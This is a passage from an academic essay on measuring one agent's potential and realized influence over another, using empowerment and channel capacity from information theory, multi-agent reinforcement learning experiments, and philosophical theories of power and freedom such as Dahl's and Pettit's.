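The objection to including costs is that they are often easier to change than the wiring. If A inherits a fortune, it can afford all the 1s it wants, though B and the wire haven't changed. Harsanyi could reply that A's power really has grown, and I find it hard to see what is wrong with that as a description of A on a given day. But the reply doesn't help anyone who took the earlier, lower figure as an assurance about the future. To give such an assurance, the formula should use the largest budget A might get in the period of concern, which may be much harder to estimate than its present one.

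### What A knows how to do

Missing knowledge can limit A even when every action is effortless. Suppose B has a safe that opens with a six-digit code. A can press any six keys, so the set of all policies includes entering the right code. The capacity from A's key presses to the safe door is therefore 1 bit, whether or not A knows the code. But if A doesn't know it, A can't tell that policy apart from the 999,999 that enter a wrong code. If A can only leave the keypad alone or try one code at random, the capacity is about half a millionth of a bit. It rises to 1 bit once A is told the code.

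Salge and colleagues make a related distinction between an agent's actual empowerment and the value it would calculate from its own model of the world, which may be wrong. For the owner of the safe, the right set of policies depends on the threat. The tiny figure is correct for a stranger who gets one try, but the full bit is more accurate if the code is written on a note in the kitchen.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate influence from what an agent has learned to do. They define a skill as a policy that reacts to the states it meets, and they use the choice of skill, $Z$, as the input of the channel. Potential empowerment is then

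$$\max_{\pi} I(Z;S^+\mid s),$$

where $S^+$ is the state at a random later step and the maximum is over all the repertoires of skills that the agent could have. One network learns the skills, and another tries to work out from the later state which skill the agent was using. The better its guesses, the higher the estimate. Eight skills that it could always tell apart would give 3 bits. Training never finds the best possible repertoire, so the estimate is a lower bound.

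Ji and colleagues give all skills equal weight. Equal weights distorted the result for the ten buttons, but they are harmless here because training also determines what each skill does. With eight skills and ten buttons, training can make four skills press the tenth button and the other four press any of the remaining buttons, which gives the full 1 bit.

They then trained a second policy to seek out states where this estimate is high. In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, agents trained this way built houses at night, when enemies appear, and made and used tools. Only influence over the agent's own inventory counted. If health had counted too, an agent would have earned credit for a skill that lowers its health. A low estimate is hard to interpret, since the state may offer few possibilities or the agent may not yet have learned to use the ones it offers.

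One can also restrict the form of the rule. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, object that empowerment can keep switching between different values as the horizon alternates between even and odd. They suggest that this might be fixed by considering the sequences of states produced by stationary policies, which always respond to a given state in the same way. With two actions and four states, there are only 16 deterministic stationary policies, so the choice among them carries at most 4 bits however long the horizon. With the same two actions, a choice among fixed action sequences can carry up to one more bit with every step. However, a stationary policy can't wait three steps and then act unless the state includes a clock.

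### What A sees before it acts

Without the code, A doesn't know a fact that determines what its actions will do. In the exclusive-or example, that fact is the result of a fair coin toss. B's next state is 1 if A's signal and the coin differ and 0 if they match. A's influence is 0 if it must act before the toss and, as before, 1 bit if it sees the coin first. Seeing the coin gives A four strategies, though it still has only two actions, because a strategy specifies an action for each result of the toss.

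| Strategy | Signal if the coin is 0 | Signal if the coin is 1 | B's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| copy the coin | 0 | 1 | always 0 |
| oppose the coin | 1 | 0 | always 1 |

If A has to fix its signal before the coin toss, it can only choose "always 0" or "always 1", which have the same effect on B. The 1 bit comes from A choosing with equal probability between copying the coin's result and sending its opposite.

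Claude Shannon studied this situation in 1958 for channels whose condition the sender can see before sending each symbol. He showed that such a channel has the same capacity as an ordinary channel whose inputs are strategies instead of symbols. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then works as before, with one row for each strategy, but two actions and 20 possible observations already give more than a million rows.

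The signals alone are not enough as the input, even under the best policy. When A copies the coin half the time and opposes it half the time, it sends a 0 in half of all cases, whichever state B ends up in. A's signals and B's states therefore share 0 bits of information. A chooses B's state every time, but even a perfect record of the signals and states would show no connection between them if it left out the coin.

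Over longer horizons, maximizing over fixed action sequences can undervalue a good position. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) compared fixed (open-loop) sequences with policies that react to each new state, using a noisy grid world. In the open centre of the grid, longer fixed sequences made the agent more likely to be reset, so the centre scored poorly and a corridor in the corner scored best. With reactive policies, the centre scored best, and its value grew with the number of steps. They conclude that one shouldn't use open-loop policies even to measure empowerment.

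Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, offer a measure for agents that react as they go. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the agent's actions and $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ its sensor readings after each of them. Process empowerment is

$$E_{\text{process}}(s)=\max_{\pi} I(Z_n\,;\,X_1,\dots,X_n,Z_1,\dots,Z_{n-1}\mid s),$$

where each action may depend on all earlier actions and readings. Without noise, it equals open-loop empowerment, because the agent can predict everything it is going to see.

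Tiomkin and colleagues' main example is a narrow bridge over water in a strong wind, leading to a large open area where the agent could do much more. An agent that commits to a sequence of steps in advance will probably be blown off, while one that observes its position can correct its course. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, so an agent that moves towards higher values stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises all the way across. In a second test, an agent in a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle combined a simple plan to walk right with moves that raised its empowerment. Open-loop empowerment guided the agent around the obstacle when there was no noise, but once a fifth of the moves were random, only process empowerment still worked. Tiomkin and colleagues expect feedback to matter even more between two agents that react to each other, but they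 leave that case to later work.

Process empowerment has a serious flaw as a measure of influence over someone else, because it counts the readings along the way as part of the input. As Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore includes whatever those readings reveal about the outcome, even if the agent did not affect the outcome. In the coin example, the coin is such a reading. If A always sends 0, B's state equals the coin, and the formula gives 1 bit although A never varies its signal. It still gives 1 bit if somebody cuts the wire and B copies the coin.

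They suggest a purer version that would leave the readings out of the information but still let the actions depend on them, though they don't yet have an algorithm for it. I doubt the purer version would solve the problem in this example. When A copies and opposes the coin equally often, A's signals share no information with B's states, so this version would give 0 for the policy that gives A complete control.

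The closed-loop capacity of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues uses directed information instead, and conditions on the coin as part of the history. It handles both of these cases correctly. But if the history includes a coin that A can't see, it gives 1 bit to an A that has no means of steering B. (This can't happen in their own model, where the person sees every state.)

| Situation | Strategies as inputs | Process empowerment | Directed information, given the coin |
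|---|---|---|---|
| A sees the coin and may use any policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sees the coin but can only send 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A sees the coin, the wire is cut and B copies the coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A doesn't see the coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the capacity with strategies as inputs matches A's ability to choose B's state in all four situations. Calculating it requires knowing what A can see when it acts, which a record of A's past actions may not include.

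## How the other agent's policy changes the result

However many policies A can choose from, the channel still contains B's policy. Suppose both agents act at once. Let $W$ be B's action and $\beta(w\mid s)$ the policy by which B chooses it. The channel from A's action to B's next state is then

$$p_\beta(y\mid x,s)=\sum_w \beta(w\mid s)\,p(y\mid x,w,s).$$

The last factor is the probability of each next state given each pair of actions. Changing the other agent's policy $\beta$ changes the channel, and usually its capacity, even if these probabilities stay the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore write a person's empowerment as conditional on the robot's policy.

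*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses the same dependence to measure how much empowerment a bystander loses because of an assistant. It compares the bystander's average empowerment under the assistant's current policy with the average under a reference policy. The difference combines the loss from the assistant more often taking actions that trade away the bystander's empowerment with any gain from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. The bystander can lose empowerment this way even if its own behaviour stays the same.

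### Three assumptions about B

We can keep B's policy as it is now, $\beta_0$, or vary it as well. Writing $I_{\pi,\beta}$ for the mutual information between A's action and B's next state under the two policies, this gives three values:

$$C_{\text{now}}=\max_\pi I_{\pi,\beta_0},\qquad C_{\text{responsive}}=\max_\beta\max_\pi I_{\pi,\beta},\qquad C_{\text{resisting}}=\min_\beta\max_\pi I_{\pi,\beta}.$$

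For the second value, B is as responsive to A as the wiring allows, and for the third, B resists A's influence as well as it can. The first value always lies between these two because $\beta_0$ is one of the policies B could adopt.

The three values can differ widely. Suppose B's next state is the exclusive-or of the two agents' actions, as with a staircase light that has a switch at each end. If B always chooses 0, its next state equals A's action, and if B always chooses 1, its next state is the opposite of A's action. A's capacity is 1 bit in both cases. If B chooses 1 at random with probability $r$, and A can't see the choice, B reverses A's signal in a share $r$ of cases and the capacity is $1-h(r)$.

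| B chooses 1 | A's capacity |
|---|---|
| never, or always | 1 |
| in 10% of cases | 0.531 |
| in 25% of cases | 0.189 |
| in half of cases | 0 |

The second row has the same channel as the running example. The 0.531 bits in the running example could therefore come from a perfect wire and a B that reverses A's signal one time in ten, in which case the three values are 0.531, 1 and 0. They could also come from a faulty wire that B can do nothing about, in which case all three values are 0.531. The channel's four probabilities are the same in both cases, although B can change A's influence only in the first.

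The value in the last row is 0 only if A can't see B's coin. If B instead alternates between 0 and 1, it still chooses 1 half the time, but an A that has noticed the pattern can predict B's next action and adjust its own, so it has the full 1 bit. More generally, the result depends on which agent sees the other's action before choosing its own.

| Who sees what | B's best resistance | A's capacity | Who decides B's next state |
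|---|---|---|---|
| A sees B's action before acting | none | 1 | A |
| neither sees the other's action | a private fair coin | 0 | nobody |
| B sees A's action before acting | choosing its own action to suit | 0 | B |

In the middle row, the coin B uses to resist A deprives both agents of control over B's state. B could instead follow its own plans, provided they look like coin tosses to A. If A then happens to send the same signal every time, B gets the state it wants at each step while A's capacity stays at 0.

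When neither sees the other's action, it also makes no difference which agent has to announce its policy first, as long as the announcement covers only the probabilities and not the individual choices. Mutual information is concave in A's weights and convex in the channel, and B's probabilities enter the channel linearly. The minimax theorem of game theory then gives

$$\min_\beta\max_\pi I_{\pi,\beta}=\max_\pi\min_\beta I_{\pi,\beta}.$$

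If nobody knows B's policy, the calculation has to assume one, and an assumption that looks neutral may not be neutral. In Guckelsberger and colleagues' dungeon game, the enemy has to predict the player's next move to calculate its own empowerment and transfer empowerment, and it assumes that every move is equally likely. In the exclusive-or example, the same assumption would make B the best possible resister and reduce A's capacity to 0, although a real B that had never thought about A would probably be more predictable.

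How well B can resist depends on the wiring. Here are three cases.

| Wiring and B's present policy | B as now | B responsive | B resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| exclusive-or, with B choosing 1 in 10% of cases | 0.531 | 1 | 0 |
| a deal that needs A's offer and B's acceptance, with B ready to accept at random half the time | 0.322 | 1 | 0 |
| a door that A locks or unlocks, with a lock that does the opposite one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

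B can refuse every deal, so resisting takes no randomness in the second case. In the third, whether B's door is locked doesn't depend on B at all. The resisting value is the influence that A has whether B likes it or not, which makes it a good measure for jailers and a poor one for salespeople. (Threats are harder to place, since they work through what B expects A to do.)

### Influence on B's actions

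A can lock B's door without B's help, but B will sign a contract only if B's own policy leads it to sign. If we measure influence on B's later action instead of its state, everything therefore has to pass through B's policy. Suppose A affects B's later action only through B's sensor reading $Z_B$. By the data-processing inequality,

$$I(X;W\mid s)\le I(X;Z_B\mid s).$$

For example, if B hears each of A's signals correctly 90% of the time, A's capacity to affect what B hears is 0.531 bits. A's capacity to affect B's action is also 0.531 bits if B always does what it hears. It is 0.320 bits if B does the opposite 10% of the time, and 0 if B ignores what it hears.

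The resisting and responsive values are much less useful here than the value for B's actual policy. The resisting value is always 0, because B can do the same thing whatever it senses. The responsive value equals A's capacity to affect B's sensors, provided B has at least as many actions as possible sensor readings. So if B's boss and a stranger can say the same things to B equally clearly, these two values are the same for both of them. B does what the boss says and not what the stranger says, but this changes the result only when the calculation uses B's actual policy.

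Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, used this kind of influence to train cooperating agents. Agents that learn together often come to rely on their partners' habits, and then fail when a partner does something else. The researchers wanted agents that watch and respond. They define transfer empowerment from A to B's action as

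$$E_{A\to B}(s_t)=\max_{\omega} I(X_t;W_{t+1}\mid s_t),$$

where $\omega$ is a hypothetical policy for A. Salge and Polani's version, with B's sensors as the receiver, includes changes that A makes to B's surroundings even if B ignores them.

During training, they add an estimate of this quantity to the reward for the task. In the fuller account by van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, the estimate takes four steps:

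1. A neural network that stands for $\omega$ proposes an action for A.
2. A second network predicts what the agents would observe next.
3. B's current policy chooses a response.
4. A third network, the decoder, tries to work out from the response which action the first network proposed.

The score is the average of $\log q(x\mid w)-\log\omega(x)$, where $q(x\mid w)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the proposed action. It is a lower bound on the mutual information. Training raises the score by improving the networks for $\omega$ and the decoder, which brings the estimate closer to A's true capacity, and by changing B's policy, which raises the capacity itself. The capacity therefore moves from its present value towards the responsive one, and the task reward is meant to stop B from reacting in useless ways. A's proposed actions earn no task reward, and A doesn't have to carry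 them out.

Transfer empowerment doesn't depend on how often A actually sends each signal. This is the main difference from the reward of Jaques and colleagues, which A could increase by sending signals that the task doesn't need. Van der Heiden and colleagues argue that their reward can therefore stay in place after the agents have found a good routine, whereas the reward of Jaques and colleagues may disturb that routine.

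*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It measures how much more certain other agents' decisions become after an agent acts, and shows that this quantity is a mutual information. It uses the term "instrumental empowerment" only when the acting agent's policy maximizes that information.

The training method may have a flaw. In the full formula, the decoder also receives the agents' next observations. In the tasks described below, these include the message that A has just sent, so a decoder could recover the message without using B's response. The score might then partly reflect what reaches B's sensors, which the researchers wanted to avoid measuring.

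### Early results with speakers and listeners

Both papers tested the method on simulated pairs of agents. In each pair, a speaker that can't move knows which of several landmarks is the target. The listener can move, but it has to learn what the speaker's symbols mean to find out which landmark is the target. The easy task, from 2020, had three landmarks and three symbols, so each landmark could have its own symbol. The harder task had six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that only the speaker could see. The baseline was MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents together that evaluates each agent's actions using what all the agents observe.

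| Training method | Target reached, easy task | Target reached, harder task | Obstacles hit, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 92.0% | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Jaques reward | 88.0% | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1% | 61.1% | 31.1% |

The three methods performed similarly in the easy task, and transfer empowerment did much better than the other two in the harder one. The 2022 paper's results are more mixed. It used three tasks and reported the listener's average distance from the target, where lower is better.

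| Training method | Simple | Challenging | Hard | Obstacle hits, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Jaques reward | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

In the simple task, transfer empowerment left the listener nearly twice as far from the target as the baseline did. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that the extra reward interfered with an easy strategy, a problem they had hoped to avoid. In the hard task, transfer empowerment beat the baseline on both obstacle hits and distance from the target. The Jaques reward led to the fewest obstacle hits in that task but the greatest distance from the target, as would happen if the listener stayed away from everything.

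These are early results, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. The learning curves average only three training runs. The researchers also built transfer empowerment on top of MADDPG, but their version of the Jaques method was decentralized, so some of the gap may come from other differences in training, not the choice of reward.

They also held each of the speaker's symbols constant for several steps to see how the trained listeners would respond. The listener trained with transfer empowerment responded to the symbols with almost perfectly distinct movements, and stood still for one of them. The baseline listener's movements were less distinct, and in the hard task it never used its waiting action. Training with transfer empowerment therefore probably increased the speaker's potential influence over the listener, though the paper doesn't give a value in bits.

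The experiments test which reward is more useful for training cooperative agents, as scored by distances, collisions and targets reached. They don't test which measure accurately reflects the speaker's power, because nobody compared either measure with an independent judgment of that power.

### Agents that share an outcome

Capacities calculated for one agent at a time can't always be reached at the same time. In the exclusive-or example, A's capacity over B's next state is 1 bit if B's action is constant, and B's capacity over the same state is 1 bit if A's action is constant. But the state can only be 0 or 1, so it can't carry 1 bit from each of them.

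Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, treat such cases as a multiple-access channel, which has several senders and one receiver. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rates at which the two agents send information into the shared state, then

$$R_A\le I(X;Y\mid W),\qquad R_B\le I(W;Y\mid X),\qquad R_A+R_B\le I(X,W;Y).$$

In the exclusive-or example, each limit is at most 1 bit. The agents can therefore divide a single bit between them, but they need some coordination to do it well when neither sees the other's actions. If they act independently and want equal shares, they do best by each choosing 1 about 12% of the time, which gives each of them about 0.21 bits. If they take turns using a shared clock and the waiting agent always chooses 0, each has 1 bit half the time, or 0.5 bits on average.

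Coordination can also increase the total. Suppose that A and a third agent, C, both act on B. B's next state matches their actions if they agree, and a fair coin decides it if they don't. In this channel, which Capdepuy and colleagues also examine, A's capacity over B depends heavily on what C does.

| C's policy | A's capacity over B |
|---|---|
| toss a private fair coin | 0.189 |
| always act the same way | 0.322 |
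| do whatever A does | 1 |

So A can gain influence over B when C starts following A, even if B and the connections between the agents stay the same. Treated as one sender, A and C have at most 0.5 bits of influence over B when they act independently and 1 bit when they coordinate. Capdepuy and colleagues looked for larger gains by sampling about 1.5 million channels with two senders, two actions per sender and four outcomes. Coordination at most doubled the capacity in these samples, but they didn't prove that this limit always holds.

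The gain was much smaller in their example of two agents on a row of cells, where each can step left, step right or stay. When the agents start with two empty cells between them, each of the nine pairs of moves has a different result, so their joint capacity is $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits and coordination adds nothing. When they start side by side, they block each other and only six results are possible. The capacity is then 2.5 bits if they act independently and 2.58 bits if they coordinate.

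### Freedom and mutual constraint

In larger groups, the policies of all the other agents are part of each agent's channel. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) studied how crowding affects an agent's own empowerment. Their agents moved at random on a grid, couldn't enter occupied cells and sensed how many others were nearby. The researchers recorded what every possible move would have led each agent to sense. One-step empowerment was highest at an intermediate density and low when the grid was nearly empty or nearly full.

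They interpret this as a trade-off between freedom and mutual constraint. An agent with too few neighbours has little structure to affect, and one with too many can't move. The point about crowding is convincing, but the low empowerment with few neighbours follows largely from the choice of sensor. An agent that senses only its neighbours has nothing to sense when it is alone, so its empowerment must be 0 even though it can move freely. If it could sense its own position, it would have a good deal of empowerment.

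In a companion experiment, each of two agents sensed its own position and, in some versions, part of the other's. Their empowerment increased only when they could block each other and also sense something about each other's position. This makes sense if an agent's empowerment includes some influence over where the other ends up, but only when the agent can perceive that influence.

In their last experiment, Capdepuy and colleagues had 1,000 agents move towards the surroundings the agents had found most empowering. After every million moves, the researchers recalculated empowerment from everything recorded so far and used the new values to guide the next million. The agents formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them, and average empowerment sometimes rose quickly while the clusters were forming. None of these arrangements lasted. Although the rules of movement never changed,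 the agents' capacities did, because their neighbours were behaving differently.

### Other agents as interference

The agents in these experiments estimate their capacities from records of how others behaved. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah and colleagues calculate them from a model of the dynamics, in which each agent tries to control its own future state and everyone else's actions count as noise. In the simplest case, with one number for each agent's action and state, A's empowerment is

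$$E_A=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P_A}{N+g^2P_B}\right).$$

This is the earlier formula for actions of limited strength, with B's pushes added to the noise. The factor $g$ is the fraction of B's push that reaches A. With $N=1$ and $P_A=15$, if B's pushes add 4 to the noise, A's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1 bit.

Shah and colleagues determine what the other agents do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Each agent in turn finds its best distribution of actions given the noise from the others' current distributions, and the process repeats until no agent's distribution changes. This adds a fourth assumption about B to the three above, that B interferes with A by pursuing its own influence, without helping A or trying to resist it. As before, the agents use these distributions only to score states. When an agent chooses its real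 action, it assumes that the others do nothing during that step.

The first experiment used two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, and an elastic tendon joined their tips. Each agent sensed only its own angle and worked to raise its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, that agent tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. With motors of similar strength, both could get upright together, though each then generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent had in the unequal case. When only the right-hand agent's goal was changed, so that it worked to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent got upright even with motors that were too weak to lift it under the original goals.

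The second test was a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to align with their neighbours. Without further control, they all ended up heading the same way and their average empowerment fell, because an agent surrounded by aligned neighbours has little control over its own heading. When each agent steered to raise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a version with 100 agents, one was the leader and the other 99 steered to raise its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others aligned with each other and lost much of their freedom to choose a direction.

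None of these values measures A's influence over B. Shah and colleagues note that empowerment could also measure influence over others, but they leave that to future work. In the one-number case, the same calculation works with B's push on A as the signal and A's own push as part of the noise. With the numbers above, B's transfer empowerment over A is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+4/1)\approx 1.16$ bits if A does nothing and $\tfrac12\log_2(1+4/16)\approx 0.16$ bits if A pushes with its full strength.

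## Whether power that is never used counts as power

An agent that could greatly affect another, but always acts the same way, has a realized influence of 0 but may have a large potential influence. Long before anyone calculated either number, psychologists, political scientists and philosophers disagreed about how much power such an agent has.

### Definitions from psychology and political science

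In 1959 the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven defined A's power over B as the greatest influence A could have on B, and added that A may often choose to exert less. They described power as potential influence and influence as kinetic power.

Channel capacity is also a maximum over what A could do, but of a different quantity. French and Raven had in mind a force that pushes B in some direction. An earlier model by French, quoted by the political scientist Robert Dahl in *The Concept of Power* (1957), sets A's power over B's opinion equal to the greatest force A can exert minus the greatest resistance B can put up. If A can push with a force of 5 and B can resist with 3, A's power is 2. If A can push with 20, A's power is 17. But suppose that B can only be for or against something, and is against it unless A pushes. The channel capacity is then 1 bit in both cases, because either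 force is enough for A to decide B's position. French's model subtracts B's greatest resistance, so it is most similar to the channel capacity when B resists as well as it can.

Dahl's own definition starts from a contrast. A man on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, though they all do as he says. A policeman who makes the traffic turn has power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl measures the amount of power by the difference between two probabilities:

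$$M=P(\text{B responds}\mid\text{A acts})-P(\text{B responds}\mid\text{A does not act}).$$

Dahl illustrates this with Jones, a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%, so $M=0$. If Dahl threatens to fail him, it rises to 99%, so $M=0.98$. Dahl's power over Jones's reading therefore depends on the means available to him, just as A's capacity depends on which policies we let A choose from, so any statement about power must name the means.

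Dahl's $M$ doesn't depend on how often A acts, though people often group him with those who equate power with its use. A professor who threatens one student in a thousand has the same $M$ as one who threatens half the class. In the running example of A's signals and B's state, $M$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ whether A sends a 1 in 2% of cases or in half of them. Both $M$ and the capacity are computed from the rows of the channel. With only two actions, they are 0 in exactly the same cases, but otherwise they can differ considerably.

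| | B responds if A acts | B responds if A doesn't | $M$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl threatens to fail Jones | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.919 |
| The president appeals on television for a tax rise | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.092 |
| The same appeal, if the Senate would never act without it | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.177 |
| A father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first two rows and the last are Dahl's examples. The two appeals have the same $M$, but the capacity is higher when the Senate never raises taxes without an appeal, since a tax rise then proves that the president made one. The son would have stayed at home, but he goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay, which Dahl calls negative power. The capacity is still a full bit because it ignores direction, which is one reason to report $M$ as well.

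Dahl also writes that the absence of power is equivalent to statistical independence. This is true only if A sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't. If Dahl never threatens Jones, the realized influence in the records is 0 and $M$ can't be calculated from them, even though a threat would still work.

Once Dahl turns to real data, he has to measure something closer to realized influence. With James March and a third colleague, he ranked 34 US senators by their power over the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954. Since nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, the researchers took the vote as a sign of what the senator had worked for. Dahl points out that a senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses which side will win and votes with it would then rank highest. He calls this the problem of the chameleon. If the Senate passes half of all bills, a perfect chameleon's votes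 share 1 bit of information with the results, though the chameleon has influenced nobody. Dahl's solution is to count such votes as doing nothing, but this requires the missing records of what senators did before each vote.

In 1987, the philosopher Peter Morriss named the mistake of equating power with its use the "exercise fallacy." Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate even while the bottle is closed. Measuring A's power by its realized influence would be an instance of this fallacy, since A would then count as having no power whenever it stopped varying its actions.

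Morriss also warned against the vehicle fallacy, which is to equate a power with whatever provides it, such as the alcohol in whisky or an army's tanks. Measuring A's power by counting A's actions would be a similar mistake, because many actions can have the same effect, as with the many buttons that all turned off one lamp. Keith Dowding replies that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if we measure the resources correctly. Channel capacity partly supports his view, because it depends on what A's actions can do to B rather than on how many actions A has.

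Morriss also distinguishes ability from ableness, which depends on circumstances. A swimmer in a desert still has the ability to swim but lacks the ableness. Capacity from a given starting state resembles ableness, since it is 0 if the wire to B is cut in that state.

### The kindly master

For the philosopher Philip Pettit, unused power matters because of what it does to the person under it. Writers in the Roman tradition often discussed slaves whose masters were benevolent and never interfered, as *Being Free, Feeling Free* notes, and Pettit's republican theory of freedom takes up their example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

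1. The master can interfere with anything the slave chooses, whenever he likes, and nobody can hold him to account.
2. This master is kind and never interferes.
3. The slave therefore does as he pleases, but only because the master is willing to let him. If the master changed his mind, he would close off the same choices.
4. Someone who can choose only with another person's permission is subject to that person's will, even if the permission is silent and never withdrawn.
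5. A person who is subject to another's will in this way is unfree.
6. So the slave is unfree, although nobody interferes with him.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the case, so the dispute is mainly about steps 4 and 5. Pettit supports them by extending an argument from Isaiah Berlin, who held that a prisoner doesn't become free by losing the wish to leave. For Berlin, the door must be open whether or not the prisoner wants to go through it, and Pettit argues that it must also be open whatever the doorkeeper wants. Otherwise a slave could become free by flattering his master into letting him go where he likes, which seems no better than becoming free by giving up one's wishes.

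If the master can either permit or forbid something, his capacity over what the slave can do is 1 bit. His realized influence is 0 as long as he stays kind. The capacity doesn't depend on the master's character, and neither does domination, Pettit's term for the master's position. But domination requires a power to interfere that the other person doesn't control. A judge tightly constrained by law can send someone to prison, and an aunt can decide whether to leave her nephew a fortune. Both also have 1 bit of capacity, but Pettit wouldn't say that either of them dominates anyone merely for that reason.

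The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject step 5. As Moen explains, they hold that people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them, and that another person's mere power to prevent them doesn't make them unfree. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily rule his neighbours but hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. If there is practically no chance that the giant will interfere, Kramer thinks his neighbours lose no freedom. On Kramer's view, a slave's position is usually worse only because most masters are much more likely to interfere.

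Carter and Kramer can explain much of what seems wrong in the slave's position by counting combinations of actions. Suppose a slave may insult the master or keep quiet today, and travel or stay at home tomorrow, but the master won't let him travel after an insult. The slave can take any of the four actions, but only three of the four combinations. His empowerment is therefore $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits instead of 2. If the master would tolerate any insult, the slave has all four combinations and 2 bits of empowerment, so on Carter and Kramer's account he has lost nothing.

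Pettit answers that Carter and Kramer's view makes the link between slavery and unfreedom too loose. Goldwater describes the disagreement as being about whether that link is empirical or conceptual. Carter and Kramer hold that slaves are unfree to the extent that interference happens to be likely. Pettit holds that people either have the status of a free person, which protects them from another's control, or lack it and are subject to that control even if no interference occurs.

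But Pettit's side does consider probability. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a later defence of the theory, accepts that no protection can rule out interference completely, and argues that protections should make non-interference as probable as possible in each situation where someone has the power to interfere. So the theory depends heavily on how likely a master would be to succeed if he became hostile, but not on how likely he is to become hostile.

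Suppose someone tries to interfere with probability $r$ and, if he tries, succeeds with probability $t$. Carter and Kramer would look at the product $rt$, while Pettit would look at $t$. The table compares the kind master with a bad-tempered neighbour whom the police nearly always stop in time, and with a tyrant.

| | Tries | Succeeds if he tries | Interferes | Realized influence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
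| Kind master | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.011 | 1 |
| Neighbour | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Tyrant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The master and the neighbour are equally likely to interfere, so the probability alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Their capacities to interfere differ sharply, which fits Pettit's view. Realized influence fits neither his view nor Carter and Kramer's, because it is 0 for the tyrant, who interferes every time and so never varies his behaviour. Anyone who accepts Carter and Kramer's view should therefore measure the probability of interference directly instead of using realized influence.

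A stronger objection to Pettit also applies to capacity. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2019) criticizes the view that the mere possibility of a constraint, however improbable, makes a person unfree. Such possibilities are everywhere, so on that view nobody could ever be free. Similarly, when influence is measured by capacity, almost any stranger on a railway platform has close to 1 bit of influence over whether B survives, because they could push B in front of a train. These high values correctly describe what the strangers could do, but they don't help B decide whom to avoid.

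This objection doesn't show that the stranger lacks power. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter says that his and Kramer's earlier criticisms concerned the meaning of freedom. One can consistently hold that the giant's neighbours are perfectly free and that he has enormous power over them. The view that power is a capacity fits that description of the giant, whichever side is right about freedom.

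### A threat that works

The law protects B on the platform mainly by punishing people who push others. It leaves the stranger's capacity to push B unchanged, but it may well change how the stranger behaves.

Suppose B can obey A or disobey. Disobeying adds 1 to B's payoff, and punishment subtracts 3. A sees what B does and punishes only disobedience. If B knows this, it compares 0 for obeying with $1-3=-2$ for disobeying and obeys, so A never has to punish B.

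A's realized influence on B's state is 0, because A does the same thing every time. A's potential influence on that state is 1 bit, because A could either punish B or leave B alone. But this capacity doesn't explain why B obeys, since A can punish B only after B has chosen. B obeys because of the policy it expects A to follow. The table shows B's best choice under each policy A could follow.

| A's rule | B's payoff for obeying | B's payoff for disobeying | B's choice |
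|---|---|---|---|
| never punish | 0 | 1 | disobeys |
| punish only disobedience | 0 | −2 | obeys |
| punish whatever B does | −3 | −2 | disobeys |
| punish only obedience | −3 | 1 | disobeys |

In all four rows, A's realized influence on B's state is 0 and A's capacity is 1 bit, but B obeys in only one. An A that always punishes has the same capacity as one that punishes selectively, but it gives B no reason to obey.

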